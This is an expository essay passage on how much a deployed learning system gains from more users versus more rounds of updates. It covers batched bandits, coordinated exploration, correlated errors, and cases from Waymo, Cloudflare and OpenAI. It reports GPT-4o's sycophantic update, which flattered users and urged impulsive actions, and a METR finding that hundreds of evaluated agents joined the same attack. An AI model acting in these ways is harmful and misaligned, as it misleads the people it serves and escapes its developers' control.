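The square-root term is √P times as large as it would be in a system that updates after each decision, or a thousand times as large for a million users, because a poor choice of probabilities affects P people before the system can correct it. This difference disappears once T is much larger than P.

With two options, one kind of user and a million users per round, however, this bound exceeds the total number of interactions for more than 4,000 rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so until then the bound guarantees nothing, since even failing in every interaction would satisfy it. Real losses can be far smaller than a worst-case bound, but the theory offers little reassurance about the first months of a large deployment. Results for the long run are more favourable. *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021)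 shows that regret still grows only with the logarithm of T if there are enough batches.

### When a large batch explores too much

Suppose again that users accept the known option 30% of the time. A new option has been tried 18 times and accepted twice, so the posterior for its acceptance rate is Beta(3, 17), with a mean of 15%. The chance that its acceptance rate is above 30% is about 4.6%.

In a batch of one million, Thompson sampling gives the new option to about 46,000 people. If its true acceptance rate is 15%, the service loses 0.15 acceptances per trial, or about 6,900 in total. Another 300 trials with acceptances at that rate would have been enough to bring the chance that the new option is better below one in a hundred million, and the service would have lost only about 45 acceptances. The batch is an extreme doubling round, giving the new option more than 2,500 times as many trials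 as it had in its entire history.

Each person faces the same 4.6% chance of getting the new option whether the batch contains a hundred people or thirty million, so the system is equally cautious with each of them. But the number of trials needed to judge the option does not grow with the batch, so nearly all the extra trials in a large batch are wasted. A batch of 30 million, about the number of requests Cursor would handle per round, would include 1.4 million trials and lose about 208,000 acceptances. A fixed rule that gave the new option to 0.1% of users would run 1,000 trials in the batch of one million and lose 150 acceptances.

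The problem gets worse with more doubtful options. If the assistant has 100 new options, each with its own Beta(3, 17) posterior, a user receives the known option only when all 100 draws fall below 30%. Over 99% of users therefore get one of the doubtful options until the batch ends. The rule is working as intended, because each new option has an independent 4.6% chance of being better than the known one, so at least one of the 100 almost certainly is.

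The new option does merit some trials. Under the Beta(3, 17) posterior, it has a 4.6% chance of being better, and if it is, it is better by about 4.8 percentage points on average. Knowing its true rate would therefore gain an average of about 0.0022 acceptances per later interaction, or 2,200 over the next million. That is less than a third of the batch's expected loss of 6,900. Even if the batch revealed the true rate exactly, it would take more than three million later interactions to make up that loss.

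A large batch also delays the benefit when the new option is better. If its true rate is 35%, about 954,000 of the million users still get the worse option, because the system cannot act on any result before the batch ends.

Large batches are still useful for detecting small differences between options. Che and Namkoong (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*, point out that even platforms with millions or billions of users often have too little data, because most product changes have only tiny effects. They compare the gap between options with 1/√n, where n is the batch size. One batch is enough to find the best option if the gap is much larger than 1/√n, but even many batches cannot find it reliably if the gap is much smaller. With a million users, 1/√n is 0.001, and a 15-point gap is 150 times that, so one batch is enough. But 46,000 trials would be too few to detect a gap of a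 tenth of a point.

### Smaller batches, caps and planned trials

The simplest repair is to make the first batch small. If it contains 10,000 users, about 460 of them get the new option, which loses about 70 acceptances if the option's true rate is 15%. The posterior probability that the new option is better then falls almost to zero, and practically none of the other 990,000 users receive it. If the true rate is 35%, the new option has about a 97% chance of being better after a typical first batch, so most of the remaining users get it. The small first batch improves the outcome in both cases, provided that the update is quick.

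In *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan, 2021), the algorithm sets the length of each batch as it goes. In the long run, this method matches the regret bound of updating after every decision, and it did far better than fixed batches in the paper's experiments. Chan and colleagues note that a test like the one for doubling rounds could determine when to update. In the example, the first batch would then end after 18 trials of the new option, or about 390 users, and three more doublings would bring the total to 288 trials.

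Earlier batch algorithms also used small first batches, but explored much more heavily in them. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) explains that the designers of these algorithms wanted to eliminate poor options before the final batches because those batches are exponentially larger.

Small batches are not always practical. Adding one to a count takes almost no time, but retraining a model can take hours, and some results arrive late. Che and Namkoong report that engineering difficulties and a lack of incentives discourage continual updating even at online platforms with advanced tools for experiments.

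A developer who has to keep large batches can cap the number of people exposed. Technology companies already release new features in stages, starting with a small share of users. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses a posterior to choose the size of each stage. The developer sets a limit on the release's total loss and a small probability with which the loss may exceed it. Before each stage, the algorithm finds the largest group that can receive the new version while meeting both conditions, up to half of all users.

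In the Beta(3, 17) example, suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of losing more than 100 acceptances. There is about a 5% chance that the new option's true rate is below 4.5%, which would mean losing at least 0.255 acceptances per trial. The first batch can therefore include roughly 390 trials, whether the developer has a million users or thirty million.

Li and colleagues tested their method in simulations with ten stages of 500 users and a permitted 5% risk of exceeding the loss limit. When the effect of the new version stayed constant, losses exceeded the limit in about 1.2% of runs. For a feature that starts out harmful and improves, they compared their method with a form of Thompson sampling that has an adjustable level of caution. Thompson sampling exposed too many people at the start when set to little caution, and expanded too slowly when set to more. It also exceeded the loss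 limit, which it could not take into account. Their own method failed when the new version became worse at every stage, because it predicts the next stage from earlier ones.

Another approach is to choose trials for the information they provide. In Thompson sampling, an option's share of users depends on how likely it is to be best, not on how many trials the batch already contains or how many batches remain. Before each batch, Che and Namkoong's method, Residual Horizon Optimization, calculates the shares of users that would make the final choice as good as possible, assuming the shares stay the same until the experiment ends. After the batch, it updates the posterior and recalculates the shares. In a comparison that included versions of Thompson sampling, it gave the best results in 493 of 640 test problems.

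Planning of this kind does not by itself protect users. The method's standard goal is to choose well at the end, so it ignores poor experiences during the experiment and may expose more people to them than Thompson sampling would. Che and Namkoong say that the same framework can also minimise total regret or limit how many users each option receives. In the example, a plan that weighed harms against benefits would start with a few hundred trials and expand only if the results left the new option close to 30%, where each further trial does little harm.

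## Why more users do not replace more rounds of learning

When each interaction involves a single choice, a service can learn most of what it needs in a few rounds if the batches start small and grow. Extra users are then nearly as useful as extra rounds. Tasks with many steps are harder, because what is worth trying at step ten may depend on what the system learned about step nine.

### Single choices need few rounds

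*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) starts from clinical trials, where doctors treat a group of patients at the same time and use the results to design the next trial. Its explore-then-commit rule gives each of two treatments to half of a batch, then tests whether one is clearly better. If so, every later patient gets that treatment. If the test is still undecided before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average so far, because there are no later patients who could benefit from further exploration.

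Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the idea to K options. After each batch, their method drops every option that is clearly worse than the leader. With M batches and T interactions, its worst-case regret is of the order of

√K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 1 for one batch, 2/3 for two and 4/7 for three, and it approaches 1/2, the value for a system that updates after every interaction. For a billion interactions, leaving out √K, the formula gives:

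| Batches | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 139,000 |
| 4 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 44,000 |
| Update after every interaction | 32,000 |

The number of batches needed to come close to the last figure grows only as log log T, which is about 5 for a billion interactions (using base-2 logarithms).

So few batches are enough because each one makes the next safer. With three batches, the first ends after 139,000 interactions, the second after 52 million and the third after a billion. Leaving out constants, t interactions are enough to detect a gap of about 1/√t, so any option that survives the first batch is within about 0.0027 of the best. Even if all 52 million interactions used such an option, the loss would be about 139,000. Options that survive the second batch are within 0.00014 of the best, so using one for a billion interactions would also lose about 139,000.

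This is the worst case, in which the gap is just too small to detect in time. If the gap is some fixed Δ, a system that updates constantly has regret that grows only as log T, and a batched system needs more batches to match that. It needs roughly 1/Δ² trials to detect the gap, but it does not know Δ in advance. If each batch brings the total number of trials to ten times what it was, the system runs at most about ten times as many trials as it needed, and nine batches take it from one interaction to a billion. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that with a fixed multiple of log T batches, regret is within a constant factor of what it would be if the system updated after every interaction. Gao and colleagues show that at least on the order of log T/log log T batches are necessary, even if the system chooses the batch lengths as it goes.

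A developer who only wants to identify the best option faces a similar requirement. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a method that uses close to the minimum possible number of batches. That number grows with the logarithm of T\*/T_min, where T\* measures how much data the problem requires and T_min is the lowest value of T\* in the range considered.

### Benefits that take several departures in a row

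Suppose that reorganising a program pays off only after the coding assistant has made H particular edits in a row, each a departure from its default action. If the assistant makes each departure with probability ε, independently of the others, the expected number of discoveries among N users is

N · ε^H

Suppose a system has a billion users and explores 1% of the time at each step. It would be expected to explore at one given step for 10 million users, at four steps in a row for 10 users, and at five in a row for 0.1. Each further step divides the number by 100, so a thousand times as many users would extend the sequences it can explore by only 1.5 steps.

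The exploration rate matters far more than the number of users. At a 10% rate, a billion users would be expected to discover a nine-step sequence once. At 1%, the same result would take a billion billion users. If a service grows a hundredfold, it can cut its exploration rate a hundredfold for single choices and still expect as many discoveries, but only about 2.5-fold (the fifth root of 100) for a five-step sequence.

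Even these figures are too optimistic, because ε is the chance of one particular departure. If the assistant explores 1% of the time but divides that equally among 100 alternatives, it tries each one 0.01% of the time. A billion users then produce about ten discoveries of a two-step sequence and almost certainly none of a three-step one. Ten discoveries are also weak evidence, because with an acceptance rate of 30% and the standard used earlier for experiments, they can reveal only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more.

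The formula assumes that nothing before the last step indicates progress. If each correct edit improves acceptance a little on its own, the assistant can adopt the first edit after one round, the second after the next, and so on. It then has millions of trials for each step but still needs about H rounds.

### Adaptivity, commitment and diversity

Random departures at every step are a poor way to explore long sequences. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy identify three properties that a group of learning agents needs in order to explore efficiently together:

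- Adaptivity means that each agent responds to new results from the whole group.
- Commitment means that an agent carries through a sequence of actions long enough to learn something from it.
- Diversity means that the agents divide the possibilities among themselves.

The first example, the "bipolar chain", shows why commitment matters. Agents start in the middle of a row of 100 positions. One end brings a large reward and the other an equally large penalty, but the agents do not know which is which. Every step in between carries a small penalty. As soon as one agent reaches either end, all of them learn which end has the reward. Each agent has 150 moves, and a direct walk to an end takes about 50.

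Thompson sampling fails here if the agent makes a new random draw before every move. Each draw favours left or right with equal probability, so the agent wanders around the middle. An agent that tosses a coin to choose each move has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of reaching either end within 150 moves, and usually arrives too late for the other agents to benefit. In the simulations, adding agents did not reduce the average regret.

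Diversity matters in the second example, "parallel chains". Each agent chooses one of ten routes, cannot switch, and receives a reward only at the end. A UCB method, which makes no random draws, sends every agent down the route whose reward is most uncertain. More agents did make up for this poor coordination, but the method needed 100,000 of them to match the average regret that 100 agents achieved by making independent random draws.

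Dimakopoulou and Van Roy propose "seed sampling" to provide all three properties. Each agent draws a random number z, its seed, once at the start and keeps it. Whenever the agent needs to estimate an uncertain reward, it uses

estimate = μ + σz

where μ and σ are the current mean and standard deviation of the group's shared posterior. Suppose the posterior for the reward at the end of a route has mean 10 and standard deviation 4. An agent with z = 1.5 acts as if the reward were 16, and one with z = −0.5 as if it were 8. Since the seeds differ, the agents choose different routes. Since each agent keeps its seed, it does not change course merely because of a new random draw. When results from other agents move the mean to 9 and shrink the standard deviation to 1, the two estimates become 10.5 and 8.5, and the agents' behaviour converges.

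In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through random networks of 100 points. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 49.9% higher with the UCB method and 191% higher with a new Thompson draw at every step.

*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) adapts the method to neural networks. Each agent adds its own fixed random noise to the shared results before training on them. The test task is to swing up a pole that hangs from a moving cart and balance it, with a reward only when the pole is upright and steady and the cart is near the centre. A hundred agents that acted at random 10% of the time never received a reward. Agents that used the adapted method quickly learned to balance the pole, and their average reward rose as more of them took part.

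These agents shared results continuously, which the users in one batch cannot do. In a simpler version of the pole task, Dimakopoulou and colleagues also tested agents that kept their initial draw and did not learn from the others' results, much like a deployed model between updates. Adding more agents of this kind helped far less than adding agents with seeds, if it helped at all.

### What commitment asks of one user

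A service gets far more complete trials of a long sequence by taking a small share of users through the whole sequence than by risking a departure at every step with every user. If it selects one user in a million, a billion users provide 1,000 complete trials of a ten-step sequence. If it instead departs independently at each step with a probability of 1%, the expected number of complete trials is 0.00000000001.

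Each selected user, however, receives ten departures in a row. If the user loses 0.1 on each and the sequence turns out to be useless, that user loses 1.0 in total, although the average loss over all users is a millionth of that. A rule that allows only one departure per user would forbid the trial. So would a rule that every step must do about as well as the default action, because the early edits make the program worse. The argument from scale therefore works for long sequences only if caution means selecting very few users, rather than limiting how far the system may depart from its default with any one of them.

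The service also has to choose which sequences to try. Ten alternatives at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences, so a billion users trying one each would cover at most a tenth of them. The service has to use results from early steps to decide which later steps are worth testing, and that takes several rounds.

### How many deployments a long task needs

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* how many rounds of learning are unavoidable. Their examples include recommendation systems and education software, where a large population supplies data quickly but a new strategy must pass internal tests before release.

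Their model is a task with H steps in which each combination of situation and action has d known features. Expected rewards, and the probabilities of what happens next, depend on these features through unknown weights. Each deployment collects up to N complete records of the task. The developer fixes N in advance, and it may grow only as a polynomial in d, H and the required accuracy. The goal is a strategy close to the best possible. In the worst case, the number of deployments is at least of the order of

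- dH, if everyone who reaches the same situation with the same history gets the same action during a deployment;
- H/log_d(NH), with the logarithm rounded up, if the system may randomise in any way it likes.

With ten features, 100 steps and a billion users per deployment, the second expression is about 9. With a trillion users, it is about 7. The true minimum also includes an unknown constant, but a thousandfold increase in users lowers the bound by only about a fifth.

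The reason resembles the chain calculation. If the system does not yet know what to do beyond a certain step, it can get only about log_d(NH) steps further in one deployment before too few users remain on the right path. The next deployment can start from there. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment with several stages. If the first stage does not work, patients may refuse to continue, which leaves little data about the second.

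More users could replace further rounds entirely if their number, N, could grow exponentially with the number of steps. The system could then choose actions at random in a single deployment and use the records to evaluate every strategy. But with ten actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible sequences, far too many for millions of users to cover.

Huang and colleagues also describe algorithms that come close to the lower bounds by exploring the task one step at a time. With unrestricted randomisation, H deployments are enough, although N must be larger if some features are hard to reach. Without randomisation, the algorithm needs cdH + 1 deployments, where the developer chooses c. With ten features (d = 10) and ten steps (H = 10), that is 201 deployments for c = 2 and 601 for c = 6. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the required accuracy, the guarantee requires about 10^15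 users per deployment for c = 2 and 400 million for c = 6. Tripling the number of deployments therefore reduces the users needed in each by a factor of about 2.5 million. It is not known whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

These lower bounds show only that some problems are this hard. Fewer deployments may be enough if users start in situations spread across the whole task. A coding assistant has some of this advantage, since programmers open it on half-finished projects as well as empty ones. But some situations arise only after a long run of good decisions. In the video game Breakout, for instance, a player must knock out most of the bricks before practising with a nearly empty wall.

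Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result for regret. They consider a task with a finite list of situations, A possible actions and a known reward for each. Over T repetitions of the task, regret that grows as √T requires at least the order of

H/log_A(T) + log log T

batches, and the order of H + log log T is enough. The log log T term is the same as for single choices. The other term is the price of finding out where actions lead. For ten actions, 100 steps and a billion repetitions, it is about 11.

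Enough users would remove the noise from a system's data, but *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) shows that, for one class of problems, this does not remove the need for multiple batches. In its model, a single query about an action reveals the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what follows, as if the system had repeated the action without limit. The tasks have no fixed end, later rewards count for less, and the long-run value of an action is a weighted sum of d features. A learner whose total number of queries is polynomial in d still needs at least on the order of log log d batches. With fewer, on some problems its estimate is off by at least 1, on a scale from −1 to 1, half the time.

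The value of a situation depends on the value of the next one, which the learner may not have examined yet. After the first batch of queries, information can still be missing in about d^(1/4) independent directions. The learner can identify these directions and target them in the second batch, but about d^(1/16) may remain afterward.

In practice log log d is small, so this bound rules out very few schedules. It matters mainly because no fixed number of rounds is enough for every d. The bound holds for estimating the value of a given strategy even if the learner can follow whole sequences of actions, but Johnson and colleagues prove it for finding the best strategy only when the learner queries situations one at a time. It no longer holds if the list of actions is finite. When the aim is to find the best strategy, it also fails if the data already cover enough of the task.

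### When results are slow to arrive

The time a system needs to learn is at least the number of rounds multiplied by the wait for each round's results. Adding users does not shorten that wait or greatly reduce the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Two hours each (about Cursor's pace) | One week each | Three months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 hours | 5 weeks | 15 months |
| 10 | 20 hours | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |
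| 100 | 8 days | 2 years | 25 years |

It may take months to see whether a reorganised program is easier to maintain, and the benefits of a tutoring system may not show until an exam at the end of term. When results take this long, even the five rounds that are nearly ideal for single choices take more than a year.

A developer can start a new batch every week without waiting for the last one to finish. This produces more data, but if results take three months, each batch can only draw on batches that started at least three months earlier. Ten discoveries that each depend on the one before would still take two and a half years.

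Faster signals help if they predict the slow outcome. For example, the assistant could immediately check whether a reorganised program passes its tests. Users' acceptance of the early edits would be a bad substitute, because it drops before the benefit arrives.

### Strategies that a pretrained model already knows

The chain calculation describes a system that finds each step by chance. A language model trained on a large amount of human writing can propose a complete plan for reorganising a program, because its training data contain many such plans. Its departures need not be random, and the worst-case bounds are much less relevant if the model can already predict roughly which strategies work.

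Theory supports this reply on one condition. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews what a system can learn from existing records without any new exploration. With n records of a task that has H steps and S situations, the learned strategy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

√(H³SC/n)

where C measures how well the records cover the best strategy. For every combination of situation and action, one divides how often the best strategy would produce it by how often it appears in the records, and C is the largest of these ratios. Records that resemble the best strategy have a C near 1, and a hundred times as many are necessary if C is 100.

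If the model takes each correct step in the chain with probability p, the coverage ratio for the whole sequence of H steps is 1/p^H. For 20 steps, that is about 8 when p is 90%, about a million when p is 50%, and 10^40 when p is 1%. By raising p, pretraining can make a hopeless search easy, although the ratio still grows exponentially with the number of steps. At 90%, about one user in eight would receive the complete sequence without any deliberate exploration.

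If an essential step never appears in the records, C is infinite, and even unlimited data may not reveal the best strategy. The review describes a mediocre doctor who always prescribes the same treatment to a certain kind of patient. A pretrained model is in a similar position with strategies that people have rarely or never written down.

Learning from records alone also favours familiar strategies, because the standard method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, whereas a UCB method adds a bonus for it. Suppose one strategy has an estimated success rate of 30%, give or take 1 point, and another has 35%, give or take 10. The standard method scores them 29% and 25% and chooses the first, while the UCB method scores them 31% and 45% and tries the second.

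These results concern tasks with a finite list of situations and actions. They specify what a pretrained model would have to supply but do not measure how often language models supply it.

If a model can write out, say, 20 complete strategies and one of them is good, choosing among them is a bandit problem again, and a few rounds are enough. But each trial still takes one user through an entire unfamiliar strategy. And if all 20 come from the same model, they may all leave out the same essential step.

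## Correlated errors and shared failures

The calculations so far have mostly treated each user's result as independent evidence. In practice, a server fault can lower acceptance everywhere for an afternoon, and all copies of a model version make the same mistakes. Users also influence one another, and their feedback can favour the wrong answer. All four problems limit what a system can learn from additional users, but they need different remedies.

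### Effective sample size

Suppose N programmers each accept or reject a suggestion on the same day. Each result has variance σ², and any two results have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

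Independent results would give σ²/N. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would carry as much information, is therefore

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ but never passes it. For ρ = 0.001 the ceiling is 1,000:

| Users | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

With a correlation of 0.001 between users, a billion users provide only about as much information as a thousand independent ones. Nobody could detect a correlation that small by looking at a few pairs of users. At an acceptance rate of 30%, σ² is 0.21 and the variance that all users share is ρσ² = 0.00021, so a daily swing in the overall acceptance rate with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points is enough to produce this correlation.

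Such swings come from common shocks, which are events or faults that push many results in the same direction. Averaging them out takes more days rather than more users on the same day, because each day brings a new shock. If the shocks on different days are unrelated, measuring the long-run acceptance rate with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 210 days, however many people use the service.

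### Comparing users on the same day

A developer usually wants to know which of two versions is better, and for that purpose many common shocks cancel. If the assistant assigns the versions at random to users on the same day, slow servers lower acceptance in both groups, and the difference between them hardly changes. The ceiling then depends on how much the difference itself varies from day to day. If τ is the standard deviation of that variation, N users spread evenly over D days give

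variance of the estimated difference = τ²/D + 4σ²/N

Suppose a new version raises acceptance by 1 point on average, but its longer suggestions suffer more when servers are slow, so the gain varies from day to day with a standard deviation τ of 0.3 points. An estimate of the average gain from a single day then has a standard error of at least 0.3 points, however many users it includes. With about 93,000 independent users, sampling error alone is already down to 0.3 points, so most of a day's 400 million requests add almost nothing to the estimate's precision. Averaging over nine days reduces the standard error to 0.1 points. If the gain were the same every day, τ would be zero, and adding users would keep reducing the standard error toward zero.

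The market in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* has both kinds of variation. When the platform changes everyone's payment from one day to the next, a switch from rain to sun may hide the effect, and this noise in the profit per driver does not shrink as the market grows. Small random payment changes within a day avoid the problem, but they measure how profit responds to payment only under that day's conditions. Wager and Xu point out that only data from many days can average out these conditions, since they affect everyone in the same way. Even with unlimited drivers, their guarantee improves only with the number of days.

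### When users affect one another

Assigning versions to individuals at random also assumes that one user's version does not change another user's result. Programmers on a team share code, so if half of them get an assistant that writes clearer tests, the other half benefit too, and the comparison understates the improvement.

The error can also go the other way, as when a small trial of higher pay overestimates how strongly drivers as a whole would respond. Wager and Xu cite a 1998 analysis of subsidies for attending college in which ignoring such effects made estimates wrong by a factor of about ten. A trial with more participants that still covered only a small part of the population would just measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

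One remedy is to assign versions to whole groups that have little contact with each other. But in Wager and Xu's example, a company with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample size of at most 100 if it randomises by country. This counts each country's average as one observation, because whatever sets a country apart affects all of its customers. The effective number of customers depends on ρ. If ρ is 0.001 within each country, each country's customers count as at most 1,000 independent ones, and the whole company's as at most 100,000. Having ten times as many customers in the same countries would not change either figure much.

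Munro and colleagues note that a highly connected market may offer no good way to form groups whose members trade only among themselves. The alternative is to model how users interact, as the payment scheme does, but then the answer depends on whether the model is right.

### One version behind every instance

All the cars in a driverless fleet can share the same driving habits, while human drivers each have their own. In a release dated August 20, 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, changed how its software predicts the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm.

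*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 100% of them as having a software defect that could lead them to pass school buses illegally. Most of the fleet received the faulty release in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on September 22. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between September 25 and November 14, but no collisions. It installed a correction in stages from November 5 to 17. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

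Shared software also makes pooling effective, since one correction can repair every car. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo taxi drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road, and Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But when cars with the same fault encounter the same condition, they fail together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how, on May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

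AI agents may not act independently even when a developer tries to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in one OpenAI evaluation joined the same attack, though the agents had also exchanged messages, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

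For a system that learns from its users, the number of versions can matter more than the number of interactions. Ten million conversations with one version give a precise estimate of how that version behaves, but if the outcome of training depends partly on chance, they count as only one observation for predicting how the next version will behave. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method usually produces better models needs results from several trained models, however many people use the first one.

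### Biased feedback

Random errors in feedback cancel as results accumulate, but a consistent error does not. Let b be the bias, the amount by which feedback overstates one version's advantage over another on average. The estimate equals the true advantage plus b plus a random error with variance σ²/N. Squaring the total error and averaging over the random part gives

expected squared error = b² + σ²/N

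Adding users shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it was.

Suppose a flattering version of a chatbot helps users slightly less than a plain one, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users enjoy the flattery, so their ratings overstate how much it helps by 0.05, and on average it appears to be better by 0.03. Each user rates both versions, and the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 users, chance errors are large enough that a developer who picks the higher-rated version chooses the flattering one only about 73% of the time. With 10,000 users, the developer chooses it practically every time, so adding users makes the mistake more likely.

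Randomising within a day does not remove this bias, because it favours one version. If ratings were 0.05 too high for both versions, the error would cancel in the comparison, as a common shock does.

Wider exploration can make the problem worse, because a system that selects the version with the highest measured reward also tends to select the one with the largest upward bias. For example, 100 versions might be equally good, with biases that follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Given enough data to remove all random error, the system chooses the version with the largest upward bias, whose measured reward overstates its value by about 0.05 on average. With 10,000 versions, the average overstatement rises to about 0.08.

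### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

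OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

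Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as wrong.

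The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they use the product. The same kind of feedback therefore helped train the model and judge it. If ratings lean towards agreeable answers, a larger A/B test would probably have produced the same misleading result with a smaller margin of error.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so the flawed update was in use for four to five days. OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company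 said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode also offers some support for learning at scale. Full release exposed a problem within three days that months of discussion about sycophancy and several kinds of test had not stopped. OpenAI was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. The large population supplied evidence of a problem that the averages used in the launch decision had not captured.

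### Staged release, holdouts and other safeguards

A defender of the argument from scale can reply that developers already have ways to contain shared failures. They can release a version in stages, keep some users on the old one as a holdout group, run several versions in parallel, or restore the old version automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Each method addresses some of the four problems.

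| Safeguard | Common conditions | Faulty version | Users affecting one another | Biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Helps if the stages cover varied days | Limits exposure if the fault appears early | Helps only if stages cover whole communities | No help if the same feedback decides each stage |
| Holdout group | Cancels shocks that affect both groups equally | Makes the fault easier to see | Helps only if whole communities stay on the old version | Helps only with a different measure of success |
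| Parallel versions | No help | Helps if the versions fail separately | No help | Helps only if they learn from different feedback |
| Automatic rollback | No help, and shocks can cause false alarms | Shortens the failure | No help | No help if the same feedback triggers it |

Staged release works well for faults that appear often. Waymo's school-bus fault was much rarer. Its 12 citations in about seven weeks amount to roughly one for every 1,800 weeks of driving by a single car. At that rate, a first stage of 100 cars for one week would have had about a 5% chance of producing a citation. To reach a 95% chance, Waymo would have needed almost two weeks of driving by the whole fleet. (The company's own monitoring also catches events that bring no citation, including the first known one, so the true odds were better.)

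A fault can also stay hidden through every stage of a release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an outage in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the release. On June 12, someone made such a change, and it contained blank fields that the code could not handle. The policy data, unlike the code, was not released in stages. It spread around the world within seconds, and the programs crashed repeatedly.

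A holdout group lets the developer compare the old and new versions on the same day, and keep comparing them for months. If the developer leaves 1% of a coding assistant's 100 million users on the old version, random error in that group's acceptance rate is only about 0.05 percentage points. The developer can also measure outcomes that a brief test would miss, such as whether programmers keep the code they accept. But if nearly everyone else has the new version, its effects on colleagues and markets also reach the holdout users. The comparison therefore shows what one person would gain by switching, but doesn't capture the full effect of everyone switching.

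Running several versions reduces the share of users that one fault can reach. The protection depends on how correlated the versions' faults are, and the formula for effective sample size applies again. If the correlation is 0.5 between every pair of versions, ten versions count as only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

On November 18, 2025, the internet company Cloudflare was moving customers from one version of its traffic-handling software to another. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot detector, and that its systems sent the file to every machine. The new version could not load the file and returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away many genuine visitors. Customers on the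 old version who did not use the scores were unaffected. Running two versions therefore spared some customers, but both versions depended on the same file.

An automated test detected the Cloudflare failure three minutes after the first errors, but restoring most traffic took about three hours because engineers first had to find out what to undo. The database change was being rolled out gradually, so for a while the system alternated between producing good and bad files, and the network recovered and failed again. This made the team suspect an attack. Engineers switched two services to an earlier version of the software, which reduced the damage but had the same weakness. An automatic rollback can work quickly only when it is clear which change caused the problem.

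The trigger also must not fire on common shocks. If the acceptance rate swings by 1.4 points from day to day for unrelated reasons, it will fall by at least 3 points from one day to the next about 7% of the time. A rule that reacts to such a fall would restore the old version about once every two weeks even if the new one were good. Comparing the new version with a holdout group on the same day removes most of these false alarms.

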